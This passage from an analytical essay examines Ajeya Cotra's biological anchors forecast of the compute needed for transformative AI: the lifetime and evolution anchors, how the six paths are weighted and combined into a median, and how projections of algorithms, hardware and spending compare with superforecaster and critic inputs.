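None of these gives a factor of exactly a thousand, and Cotra writes that she chose it "somewhat arbitrarily". A model that costs ten times as much to run as the brain and needs 100 lifetimes of experience, like GPT-3, would use up the whole factor. If it needed as much experience as AlphaStar, the factor would be 100,000 and the requirement 1e29. Her distribution allows for this, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the high side. (The median of 1e28 given earlier includes a further correction for amounts of compute that companies could already afford.)

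The lifetime path could be right in two ways. A transformative model might be much smaller than the brain, performing perhaps 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, and need training examples only 1 to 10 seconds long. With *K* = 1,700, even the larger model would take less than 1e26 FLOP to train. But this would require network designs far more efficient than the brain, and Cotra sees no good reason to expect that, given how other technologies compare with nature.

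Otherwise, a large model would have to learn from very little data for its size. With 1e27 FLOP, a model that performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second can train on 1e11 seconds of experience, about as much as GPT-3 had. The formula calls for thousands of times more experience for a network of that size, even if each example lasts only one second. Cotra knew of no plausible way to improve data efficiency that much within a few years.

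She also objects on economic grounds. If a human lifetime's worth of computation were nearly enough, companies could have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and several had the money. AI would have gone directly from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the economy to adding hundreds of trillions. She would have expected AI to be worth much more already if a transformative model were within reach, though she doesn't assume that markets are always right or that technology always advances smoothly.

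That is good evidence against the low end of the path but weak evidence against the rest. At her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a training run of 1e27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion in 2020. No company had spent close to that on a training run, so we can't infer from the absence of transformative AI whether 1e27 FLOP would have been enough.

The genome also gives the lifetime path some support. Its 750 megabytes can't hold most of what an adult knows, so people must acquire nearly all of it after conception. We don't know how hard it is to find a learning algorithm as good as the one people are born with, and the lifetime path includes almost no compute for that search.

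### The evolution path

The evolution path includes the entire search. On this path, human designs and training methods are no better than natural selection at producing a good learner, even if selection has to start from a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. The anchor is the product of three quantities:

seconds of evolution × animals alive at a time × FLOP/s per animal

Nearly all animals have neurons, so the first neurons probably appeared around when animals split from other complex life. Cotra puts this at about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. She takes the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes are alive today. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumes 1e4 FLOP/s for each worm. A population of 1e21 then performs 1e25 FLOP/s, or 1e41 FLOP over 1e16 seconds.

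Large brains don't change the evolution estimate much. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each would together perform 7e24 FLOP/s, about as much as all the nematodes, but for most of evolutionary history there were no people, and until recently there were very few.

An earlier estimate, in Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), starts from insects. It assumes 1e19 insects with about 1e5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplies by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons. Simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the neuron model is, or 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP in total. The bottom of the range looks too low by a factor of a thousand, since even 1 FLOP/s per neuron would require 1e34 FLOP/s, or 3e41 FLOP in total. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, their figure for a very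 simple neuron model, the total is 3e44 FLOP. Cotra's 1e41 FLOP is therefore a fairly low estimate of the computation that took place, though Shulman and Bostrom chose a neuron count on the high side.

### Why evolution may be a wasteful guide

An engineer who wanted intelligence wouldn't run evolution as it happened. Population sizes depended on the available food and space, and Cotra thinks they were probably much too large for an efficient search. Survival was also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal could easily die of bad luck.

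Shulman and Bostrom add that much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contests between parasites and immune systems. Where animals died young, they had little time to benefit from learning, and bigger brains used more energy and took longer to mature. Mutations that had always been lethal also kept recurring. Engineers could avoid most of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say how much that would lower the estimate. They mention 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude as possibilities, which is too wide a range to use as a correction.

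Existing AI also makes 1e41 FLOP look high. Animals were under strong pressure to recognise objects and control their movements, and researchers have trained models to do both reasonably well with a tiny fraction of the computation it took to evolve these abilities. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's review of the evolution path, cites an estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for training GPT-4. Cotra's ancestral population would perform that much computation in about two seconds. GPT-4 is more capable than anything two seconds of selection among worms could produce, which suggests that AI training is more efficient than evolution.

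Cotra agrees that researchers could probably do better than evolution, but she left the median at 1e41 because she had spent less time on this path than on the others and thought she might have undercounted the computation, for instance by leaving out whatever came before true neurons. A large reduction would also have put the median below that of the long-horizon path, which would be odd because the evolution path is supposed to describe a less efficient search. Her distribution has a long tail towards lower amounts, and 1e41 is best treated as a cautious upper estimate.

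### What the count leaves out

Cotra's total of 1e41 FLOP includes only nervous systems, but anyone who reran evolution on a computer would also have to simulate bodies and surroundings. The estimates that Ahuja and Schmidt collected for this extra compute differ by more than thirty orders of magnitude. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, suggested the video game Minecraft and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere as reference points. Running the hardware for these over the whole of evolution would take about 5e27 and 4e29 FLOP respectively, which is negligible next to Cotra's total. At the other extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose estimated 1e60 FLOP for simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom.

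Sempere's reference points are almost certainly too low for a full rerun. The atmospheric simulation runs at 4e13 FLOP/s, which is little more than one operation a year for each of 1e21 animals. An environment that took 1e4 FLOP/s per animal would need as much compute as the nervous systems, doubling the total. At a hundred times that rate, the total would be about 1e43 FLOP. The atomic estimate is too high, because there is no reason to think intelligence depends on getting every atom right. Shulman and Bostrom expect an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning to work better than a faithful copy of nature, and it may be able to test a creature without simulating its whole life.

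Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck. However rarely it evolves, anyone who wonders about it will live on a planet where it did. If most planets like ours never produce intelligence, the computation evolution did here understates what a typical rerun would need. Ege Erdil, whose work Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, estimated that correcting for this would add at most six orders of magnitude to the requirement, bringing it to 1e47.

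Erdil also gave a reason not to add the correction. It assumes that evolution had to get through several very unlikely steps, which tend to be spread evenly over the available time. That would put the last step around 300 million years ago. But the abilities that set humans apart seem to have developed within the past 10 million years, so they may not have involved an unlikely step.

### An estimate from sunlight

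Erdil started from the energy the Earth receives from the sun, about 4e24 joules a year, rather than from a count of animals. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 3 K, the temperature Erdil began with, this is about 3e-23 joules, so a year's energy is enough for about 1e47 erasures.

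Erdil then reduced the estimate by about eleven orders of magnitude because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, real systems use far more energy than the theoretical minimum, most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution, and the Earth's surface is at about 300 K. This leaves 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower this by replacing the theoretical minimum with the energy a person uses per FLOP. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by that figure. One version counts only the energy the brain uses, and the other counts all the food a person eats. The result is an upper bound on evolution's computation if people get more computation out of a joule than the Earth does on average.

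| Energy cost per FLOP based on | Lower estimate (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6e35 | 6e41 | 6e46 |
| A person's food | 2e35 | 2e37 | 2e40 |
| The brain's energy use | 2e36 | 9e37 | 6e40 |

Ahuja and Schmidt conclude that 2e40 is a better upper bound than Cotra's 1e41. However, their table seems to cover about one year of sunlight rather than a billion. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on about 20 watts uses 2e-14 joules per FLOP. At that rate, 4e24 joules would be enough for 2e38 FLOP in a single year, already more than their best guess for all of evolution. Their upper bound from Landauer's principle is also close to Erdil's one-year figure before any reductions. They posted the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked.

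Over a billion years, the calculation based on the brain gives about 2e47 FLOP, two million times Cotra's estimate. This is still an upper bound, but it is too high to narrow the estimate, because almost no sunlight powers a nervous system. On Cotra's numbers, the animals alive at any time perform about 1e8 FLOP for each joule of sunlight reaching the Earth, while the brain performs 5e13 FLOP for each joule it uses.

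The bound also assumes that only the activity of neurons counts as computation. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, estimates that the biosphere as a whole gets orders of magnitude more computation from sunlight than current supercomputers get from their power supply. If the chemistry inside cells counts as computation, the average joule of sunlight may not produce so much less computation than a joule used by the brain. And the bound doesn't cover simulating an environment, because a computer may need more energy to simulate a natural process than the process itself used.

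## Combining six paths into one median

Cotra combines the six conditional medians into a single forecast by assigning less probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, weighting each path, and adding the weighted distributions.

### Ruling out what companies could already afford

Some of the distributions include amounts of compute that were ordinary in 2020. The lifetime path is the clearest case. Its distribution was centred on 1e27 FLOP before any correction, but a sizeable part of it lay below the 1e23 FLOP that DeepMind had used for AlphaStar. Cotra's economic objection to that path is that some company would already have trained such a model, and she applies the same objection to all six paths.

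She therefore multiplies the probability at each level of compute by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is 0 below 1e23 FLOP and 1 above 1e27. Between them it rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 1e24 keeps a quarter of its original probability, 1e25 keeps half and 1e26 keeps three quarters. This removes about 30% of the lifetime path's probability, 10% of the short path's and less than 5% of any other path's. She then rescales each distribution so that it adds up to 100% again.

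The lifetime median rose to 1e28 because everything the cut removed lay below the old median. Of the remaining 70 percentage points, 35 must lie above the new median, so it is at the 65th percentile of the old distribution.

A path that loses 30% of its probability also becomes less believable, which the scaling hides. By Bayes' rule, its weight should fall by 30% relative to a path that lost nothing. Cotra makes this adjustment by judgement when she sets the weights. She says it lowers the lifetime path's weight by nearly a factor of two, though a 30% loss corresponds to a factor of only 1.4. The difference matters little, because even undoing the cut altogether would raise the lifetime path's weight only from 5% to about 7% and lower the combined median by about a factor of two.

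The market argument behind the cut assumes that a company able to train a transformative model for $10 million would have had good reason to think the run would work. The requirement also allows for two to five years of experiments, but by mid-2020 only a handful of groups had trained anything near 1e23 FLOP, and they had tried few designs at that scale. The absence of a transformative model was strong evidence against a requirement of 1e23 FLOP, but not strong enough to justify a probability of zero.

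*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) expresses much less confidence in the market. It adopts Cotra's distribution of requirements but assumes that investors have yet to "wake up". On this view, AI systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while investment in AI was still in the tens of billions. If investors could undervalue AI that badly in 2023, their failure to pay for a transformative model in 2020 is weaker evidence that nobody could have built one. The two positions aren't necessarily inconsistent, since investors can neglect a technology that needs a decade of spending and still fund one that costs $10 million.

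Later evidence supports the cut. Cotra later decided that compute in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she assumed, so 1e27 FLOP would have cost about $1 billion rather than $10 billion. The market argument therefore extends to an order of magnitude more compute. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at about 5e25 FLOP. That run used better algorithms than those of 2020 and still didn't transform the economy, so the same compute with 2020 algorithms would almost certainly have fallen short too. Cotra's cut left two thirds of the original probability at that level, which in hindsight was too much.

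### The weights

Cotra starts with the evolution path, which requires the most compute. She gives a 90% chance that this much compute or less would be enough, which leaves 10% for a requirement larger than any path predicts. She could accept 25% for that last possibility, but doesn't see how anyone would defend 50%. One of her reasons is that training already looks more efficient than evolution. The other is that hardly any experts had thought about training runs of 1e41 FLOP, so she doubts that even they could be confident such a run would fail. It would be about eighteen orders of magnitude larger than AlphaStar's, with room for a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than any in 2020 and for far more data than the trends imply it would need.

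She then gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon path, or one needing less compute, would work. She treats this path as a cautious default because it uses ordinary network designs and assumes that nobody finds a way to avoid training on examples lasting months or years. The requirement would be higher only if gradient descent could not find a good model, perhaps because it always gets stuck on mediocre ones, or if the estimates of model size or data were much too low. She saw no positive reason to expect either. Models in 2020 were poor at learning new skills quickly, but she would expect that under her framework, which places them somewhere between a bee and a mouse. Even so, she can see how someone might put the chance at one third.

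For the cheaper paths she set the weights one at a time:

- The lifetime path gets 5%. The market argument counts against it, and models have consistently needed many more examples than people do.
- The short-horizon path gets 20%. Several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the cost of training.
- The genome path gets 10%, mainly for its looser reading, in which the genome only limits how many examples have to be long.
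- The medium-horizon path gets 30%, the most of any. A model trained on examples lasting hours or days should be able to do much more valuable work than one trained on seconds or minutes. And if learning new skills naturally calls for examples several months long, researchers would have to shorten them by only two or three orders of magnitude to reach the medium range, compared with five or six for the short range.

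These four weights add up to 65%, so the long-horizon path gets the remaining 15 points of the 80%, and the evolution path gets the 10 points between 80% and 90%. The path she calls the default has half the weight of the medium path.

| Path | Path median (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 35% |
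| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | higher | 10% | 100% |

No calculation produces any of these weights. Cotra says herself that they are "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

### Finding the combined median

The probability that *x* operations would be enough is the weighted sum of the probabilities under each path:

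*P*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of a path and *P*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability, given that path, that the requirement is *x* or less. The combined median is the value of *x* at which *P*(*x*) reaches 50%.

The three paths that need the least compute supply 35 points, and the medium path raises the running total to 65, so the total reaches 50 roughly halfway through the medium path. If the distributions didn't overlap, the combined median would be exactly the medium path's median, 3e34.

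The paths' distributions overlap, which raises the combined median slightly. If each path is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, a simplification of Cotra's curves, about 6 of the 35 percentage points from the lower-compute paths lie above 3e34 FLOP. Most of these come from the genome path, whose median is close to that value. Only 2 percentage points from the long and evolution paths lie below it. The total probability at or below 3e34 FLOP is therefore 46%, and it reaches 50% at about 1e35 FLOP. With standard deviations from two to five orders of magnitude, the median stays between 7e34 and 2e35 FLOP.

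The last 10% covers requirements "higher than any path predicts", which isn't a specific number, so Cotra draws an arbitrary dummy distribution on the right of her chart to make the probabilities add up. When she forecasts dates, she assumes that in this case transformative AI doesn't arrive this century. Where exactly this 10% lies doesn't affect the median, as long as it is above the median. If we leave it out and assume that one of the six paths is right, the median falls to about 2.5e34.

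Averaging the logarithms of the path medians, using the six weights scaled up to 100%, is an unreliable way to estimate the combined median. The average depends on how far away the extreme paths are, while the median depends mostly on how much weight lies on each side of it. Here the average is 34.55, or about 4e34 FLOP, which is close to the median. But if Erdil's correction for luck moved the evolution path from 1e41 to 1e47, this FLOP estimate would rise almost fivefold and the median would barely change. Averaging the FLOP figures themselves would be worse, because the evolution path would dominate and the result would be about 1e40.

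### Why later authors quote different figures

Later work that relies on Cotra's distribution puts its centre at different values. One popular summary gives a median of 1e35, and Davidson's median is 1e36. *GATE* uses 1e36.5, or about 3e36, which it describes as a rough central estimate from Cotra.

Cotra's weights imply a median of 1e35. The higher figures probably come from different ways of handling the ends of the distribution. Raising the chance of "none of these" from 10% to 25%, which Cotra considers defensible, would raise the median to 3e36. *GATE* also allows only values between 1e33 and 1e41. On the bell-curve approximation, about a third of Cotra's probability lies below that range and less than a fifth above it, so excluding both ends raises the median to just over 1e36. Davidson and *GATE* also set a more demanding target than Cotra, AI that can do essentially every task, though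 both take their numbers from her distribution.

A factor of ten or thirty is small compared with the spread of the paths, but larger changes in the median affect the speed of the transition to full automation as well as its date. Davidson's median estimate is that AI will take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. In a forum post on the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson calls 1e36 "pretty large" and says that with a median of 1e31, the chance of a transition shorter than three years would be about 70%.

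### How far the median moves

The table below changes one assumption at a time. Effects are in orders of magnitude, so +1 means ten times as much compute. The last column uses the bell-curve approximation, starting from a combined median of 1e35.

| Change | Effect on the medium path | Effect on the combined median |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's speed, and so model size, ten times higher | +1.8 | +1.6 |
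| Number of examples up by one standard deviation | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Exponent α raised from 0.8 to 1, keeping the data needed by a 1e12-parameter model fixed | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Exponent α raised from 0.8 to 1, keeping *K* fixed | +2.9 | +2.6 |
| All network weight moved to the short horizon | −3.5 | −2.9 |
| All network weight moved to the long horizon | +3.5 | +3.1 |
| "None of these" raised from 10% to 25% | none | +1.4 |
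| Short path given half the weight, the rest scaled down | none | −2.0 |
| Long path or cheaper cut from 80% to one third, evolution path given the difference | none | +4.7 |

Each order of magnitude in model size adds almost two to training compute, because a larger model takes more compute to run and needs more data. Horizon length spans nine orders of magnitude, but Cotra spreads her weight across that range, so the combined median moves by less than nine. If researchers found out which third of the range was right, the median could still move by about three orders of magnitude in either direction.

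The two rows for α differ because changing the exponent changes the slope of the line relating data to model size, so the result depends on which point on the line is held fixed. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) says that the 0.8 came largely from one 2020 study of language models. If the amount of data for a trillion-parameter model is already known, replacing 0.8 with Chinchilla's 1 affects only the extrapolation from there to 3e14 parameters, and the correction is only about a factor of three.

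The largest change in the table comes from lowering one weight from 80% to one third, a choice Cotra says she could understand someone making. This raises the median to about 5e39 FLOP, while the estimates of brains, data and horizons stay the same.

### A stable median and an uncertain spread

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found that the model's estimates barely change if one drops every path except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the high and low paths cancel out. He was unsure whether the method had worked as intended or the result was just luck.

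The arithmetic above gives the same result. With the medium path alone, the median is 3e34 instead of 1e35. But this follows from Cotra's weights, which put 35% on paths that need less compute than the medium path and 35% on paths that need more or on none of the six. The result would hold equally well if the outer paths were much too close together or much too far apart. Adding one path at 1e20 and another at 1e60, with equal weight, would leave the median almost unchanged.

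Combining the paths changes the ends of the distribution a great deal. On the bell-curve approximation, the full mixture gives about a 6% chance that 1e28 FLOP would have been enough with 2020 algorithms, compared with 1.5% for the medium path alone. The chance that transformative AI arrives early depends on the low end of the distribution, which the median doesn't describe. Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely, although the main cause was her assumption about algorithmic progress.

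Removing paths also doesn't test the assumptions they share. The lifetime, genome and three network paths all start from the same estimate of the brain's speed, 1e15 FLOP/s, and together they make up 80% of the weight. If that estimate is ten times too low, all five medians are too low, so their errors don't cancel.

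## Projecting each path's median into later years

The combined median requirement of 1e35 FLOP assumes the algorithms of 2020. To estimate when that requirement could be met, Cotra lowers it each year as algorithms improve and compares it with the compute somebody could afford for a single training run.

Each path's median training compute requirement is projected separately. A halving time determines how fast the requirement falls, and a cap on the total reduction limits how far it can fall by 2100.

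| Path | Halving time | Ceiling on improvement | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Median in 2100 (FLOP) | Ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 orders of magnitude | 1e28 | 1e26 | 2043 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 | 1e31 | 3e29 | 2040 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 | 3e33 | 3e30 | 2050 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 | 3e34 | 3e31 | 2040 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 | 1e38 | 1e34 | 2047 |
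| Evolution | 2 years | 5 | 1e41 | 1e36 | 2053 |

The dates in the last column follow from the halving times and ceilings, assuming each requirement falls at a steady rate and then stops. The other figures are Cotra's. The short path's row looks wrong, since an improvement of two orders of magnitude should lower the requirement from 1e31 to 1e29. Rounding probably explains the difference, because an unrounded median of about 3e31 would fall to 3e29.

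The paths that need more compute get larger and mostly faster improvements. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes Cotra's reason, which is that someone who thinks the requirement is already low should also expect further progress to be difficult. Researchers therefore have little left to gain on the lifetime path but could still remove a lot of waste on the evolution path. As a result, the gap between the paths shrinks from thirteen orders of magnitude in 2020 to ten in 2100, but their ranking stays the same.

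### Where the halving times come from

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also reported a halving time of about 13 months for software that solves a standard set of optimisation problems. Cotra also drew on Paul Christiano's reading of an older survey of six fields, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

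She then slowed these rates to a halving every 24 to 42 months. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, so researchers can work directly on improving the score. They could not work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, because nobody had trained one yet. Any reduction would have to come from methods developed for something else, such as language models. A transformative model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement, before its total training compute halved.

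These are reasons to expect slower progress, but they don't establish how much slower. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would want to adjust the rates in the other direction. She had spent less time on this than on any of the other three main parts of her model. Her halving times amount to efficiency gains of 22% to 41% a year, which is the source of the single 30% figure in later summaries.

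The halving times cover only gradual progress. Cotra also allows for breakthroughs that make feasible a training run that would otherwise be impossible or astronomically expensive. In the version of her spreadsheet that Hadshar used, the probability that the requirement exceeds every path's estimate is 10% in 2025 and falls to 3% in 2100. Each path gains a share of the difference in proportion to its weight.

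### What the ceilings do

Without a limit on improvement, forty halvings would reduce the medium-horizon median to about 3e22 FLOP by 2100, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3. The spreadsheet prevents this with a separate entry that caps how many orders of magnitude a path can improve by the end of the century.

The halving time and the ceiling fix how the curve starts and where it ends, but not its shape in between. The simplest version is a plain cut-off:

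*R*(*t*) = *R*(2020) × 2^(−(*t* − 2020)/*h*), until the total improvement reaches 10^*c*

Here *h* is the halving time in years and *c* is the ceiling in orders of magnitude. A tenfold improvement takes 3.32 halvings, so a path reaches its ceiling after 3.32 × *c* × *h* years. For the medium path this is 3.32 × 3 × 2, or about 20 years, which gives 2040. A curve that levelled off gradually would end at the same median in 2100 but would be higher in the 2030s and 2040s. The spreadsheet's calculations start in 2025 and include an entry for any change in the requirement since 2020. Hadshar's version leaves that entry at zero, which makes every date in the table five years later.

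With a plain cut-off, all six medians have stopped falling by 2053. The combined median, estimated with the same bell-curve approximation as earlier, falls from 1e35 FLOP in 2020 to about 1e32 in 2050 and then hardly changes for the rest of the century. The halving times therefore matter for the first two or three decades, and only the ceilings matter after that.

The ceilings on efficiency gains are guesses, because nobody can measure a limit that algorithms haven't reached yet. They are also low enough that if efficiency triples every year, as Astral Codex Ten estimates it has done, the medium path reaches its ceiling for the century in a little over six years.

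### When somebody can afford the requirement

The compute available for a training run is the money somebody will spend on it multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys. Cotra estimates that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020 and assumes that this number doubles every 2.5 years, up to a maximum of 1e24.

The doubling time of 2.5 years is a compromise between two trends. Until the mid-2000s, computers improved quickly, doubling every one to two years, but from 2008 to 2018 they took three to four. Cotra gave the older trend some weight because it had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change in hardware technology. Another reason was that a new Nvidia chip, the A100, looked like a large improvement on the one before. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls the older trend's record and the A100 weak reasons to expect a recovery, and puts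 the chance that her hardware forecast is too optimistic at about 80%.

Cotra assumes that spending on the largest training run will grow from $1 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2040, doubling roughly every two years. She based the second figure on what a company could raise. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and she thought a large technology company might borrow another 10% to 50% of its market value for a project this promising. That suggested a total budget of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040. The whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final run, leaving about $100 billion for that run.

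She assumes that long-run spending is limited to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she expects to grow by 3% a year. She compares this limit with spending on large government projects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6%, spread over its four most expensive years.

In the 2050 calculation, the amount of compute a dollar buys has doubled twelve times since 2020, to about 4e20 FLOP. The US economy has grown from about $21 trillion to about $51 trillion over the same period, and 1% of that is roughly $500 billion, enough to buy 2e32 FLOP. The chance that this is enough is the weighted sum from the previous section, with each path's median lowered to its 2050 value. The table uses the plain cut-off and the same bell curves, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

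| Path | Median requirement in 2050 (FLOP) | Chance that 2e32 is enough | Weight | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e26 | 98% | 5% | 4.9 |
| Short horizon | 3e29 | 83% | 20% | 16.5 |
| Genome | 3e30 | 73% | 10% | 7.3 |
| Medium horizon | 3e31 | 61% | 30% | 18.2 |
| Long horizon | 1e34 | 29% | 15% | 4.3 |
| Evolution | 3e36 | 8% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 90% | 52.0 |

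Cotra's own model gives about 46% for 2050. The simplified version would give the same answer with a fifth of the compute, so the gap is small for estimates of this kind. Part of the gap probably comes from curves that level off gradually instead of stopping abruptly. For instance, the spreadsheet's doubling time for spending applies only at the start of the period.

Cotra repeats the calculation for every year to forecast the chance that somebody could afford the training run: about 8% by 2030, 18% by 2036, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. These dates could be too early for transformative AI, because building and deploying the model would take additional time. They could also be too late, because many smaller systems might transform the economy before anybody could afford such a large run. Since she sees reasons for error in both directions, Cotra takes the date of affordability as her central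 estimate for transformative AI.

She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the conservative inputs gave a chance of 2% by 2036 and 60% by 2100, with a median of 2090, and the aggressive inputs gave 45% by 2036 and 90% by 2100.

In his walk-through of the report, *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander tried his own changes and found that they made little difference. He gave five of the paths 20% each and dropped the genome path, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, and lowered economic growth to 2%. He also slowed the fall in hardware prices to a halving every 3.5 years and sped up algorithmic progress to a halving every 1.5 years. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes push the median in opposite directions, so this is a weak test of how much the result depends on its inputs.

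### The forecasting tournament's inputs

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, people with very good records in earlier forecasting competitions. Some of the questions were close to Cotra's inputs for prices, spending and algorithms, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and left the 2020 requirements unchanged.

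| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 (revised in 2022 from 4e17) | 7e17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

(Hadshar lists 2.5 years for the doubling of Cotra's spending, though the argument from company budgets gives about two.)

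Using the superforecasters' medians lowers the chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 from 46% to 20%, and the chance by 2100 from 78% to 60%. The median date moves to about 2090. The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs give a median date of about 2065, and their most conservative inputs give one after 2100.

Growth in spending makes the biggest difference. The largest training run of 2050 would cost about $275 million and use about 1e28 FLOP on the superforecasters' figures, compared with $500 billion and 2e32 FLOP on Cotra's 2020 figures.

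Many of the superforecasters started from what training runs cost at the time and multiplied that by a modest factor. Several teams noted that costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for a few years. Cotra started from what a company could afford if it thought a transformative model was within reach, and worked backwards. Her approach suits this forecast better because the model is about what developers would pay for a transformative system, and the price of ordinary research projects is weak evidence of that. By the time Hadshar published the comparison in July 2023, the most expensive known training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024.

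The price forecasts are harder to compare. The tournament asked about the retail price of a chip, while Cotra included the discounts that large companies get, which she put at a factor of two or three. Some of the superforecasters also used out-of-date prices, so their forecasts implied that future computers would be worse value than existing ones.

Algorithmic progress is the one input on which the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra, but the tournament asked only about image classification, and only up to 2030. Hadshar tested whether this mattered by lengthening their halving time from 1.6 to 2.72 years, in line with Cotra's own adjustment, and the results hardly changed. This is partly because ceilings limit total algorithmic progress. Starting from 2025, the medium path reaches its ceiling of three orders of magnitude in 2041 at the faster rate, and still improves by about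 2.8 orders of magnitude by 2050 at the slower rate. The test doesn't show that algorithmic progress is unimportant, because the ceilings limit how much it can contribute.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. The direct question defined transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a single year. Even allowing for that definition, the gap is large enough to suggest that they rejected the model's requirements distribution or doubted that affordable compute would lead to transformative AI.

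### Single numbers for uncertain rates

Cotra's distribution for the 2020 requirement spans more than twenty orders of magnitude, but she uses only one number each for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, in *disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, argues that the halving times for prices and algorithms should be distributions that change over time. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* makes much the same objection and concludes that the final forecast is too narrow.

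It also predicts that better inputs will make the forecast later, mainly because hardware will probably progress more slowly than assumed. A commenter replied that uncertainty alone makes both very early and very late dates more likely, since the rates could be faster or slower than assumed.

Another possible reply is that the missing uncertainty is small compared with what the model already includes. Approximated as a bell curve, the requirement across the six paths has a standard deviation of about 4.6 orders of magnitude. The compute affordable in 2050 might be uncertain by 1.5 orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between prices halving every 2 years and every 3.5. If the two uncertainties are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total standard deviation rises only to 4.8.

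Using a single growth rate works for hardware but not for algorithms, where the gap between efficiency gains of 30% and 200% a year reaches 3.6 orders of magnitude within ten years and keeps growing. A distribution wide enough to include both rates would have put noticeably more probability on early dates, provided the ceilings were uncertain too. Alexander similarly argues that if the rates had been distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how much the results depended on algorithmic progress.

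Hobbhahn used single numbers rather than building such a model, but he changed their values. He assumed that algorithmic progress halves the compute required every 1.3 to 1.6 years and that the price of compute halves every 2.8 years. His best guess for the median was 2036, sixteen years earlier than Cotra's. He then adjusted the result by hand for the uncertainty that single numbers leave out and for events outside the model, such as wars and pandemics. These adjustments moved his median to about 2041.

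Faster algorithmic progress explains only part of Hobbhahn's earlier date. He divides the brain's speed by about three, whereas Cotra multiplies it by ten. This makes his model 1.5 orders of magnitude smaller and reduces the training compute on the three network paths by about 2.7 orders of magnitude. By 2036, his shorter halving time reduces the medium path's compute by less than one further order of magnitude.

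### How much of the forecast is Moore's law

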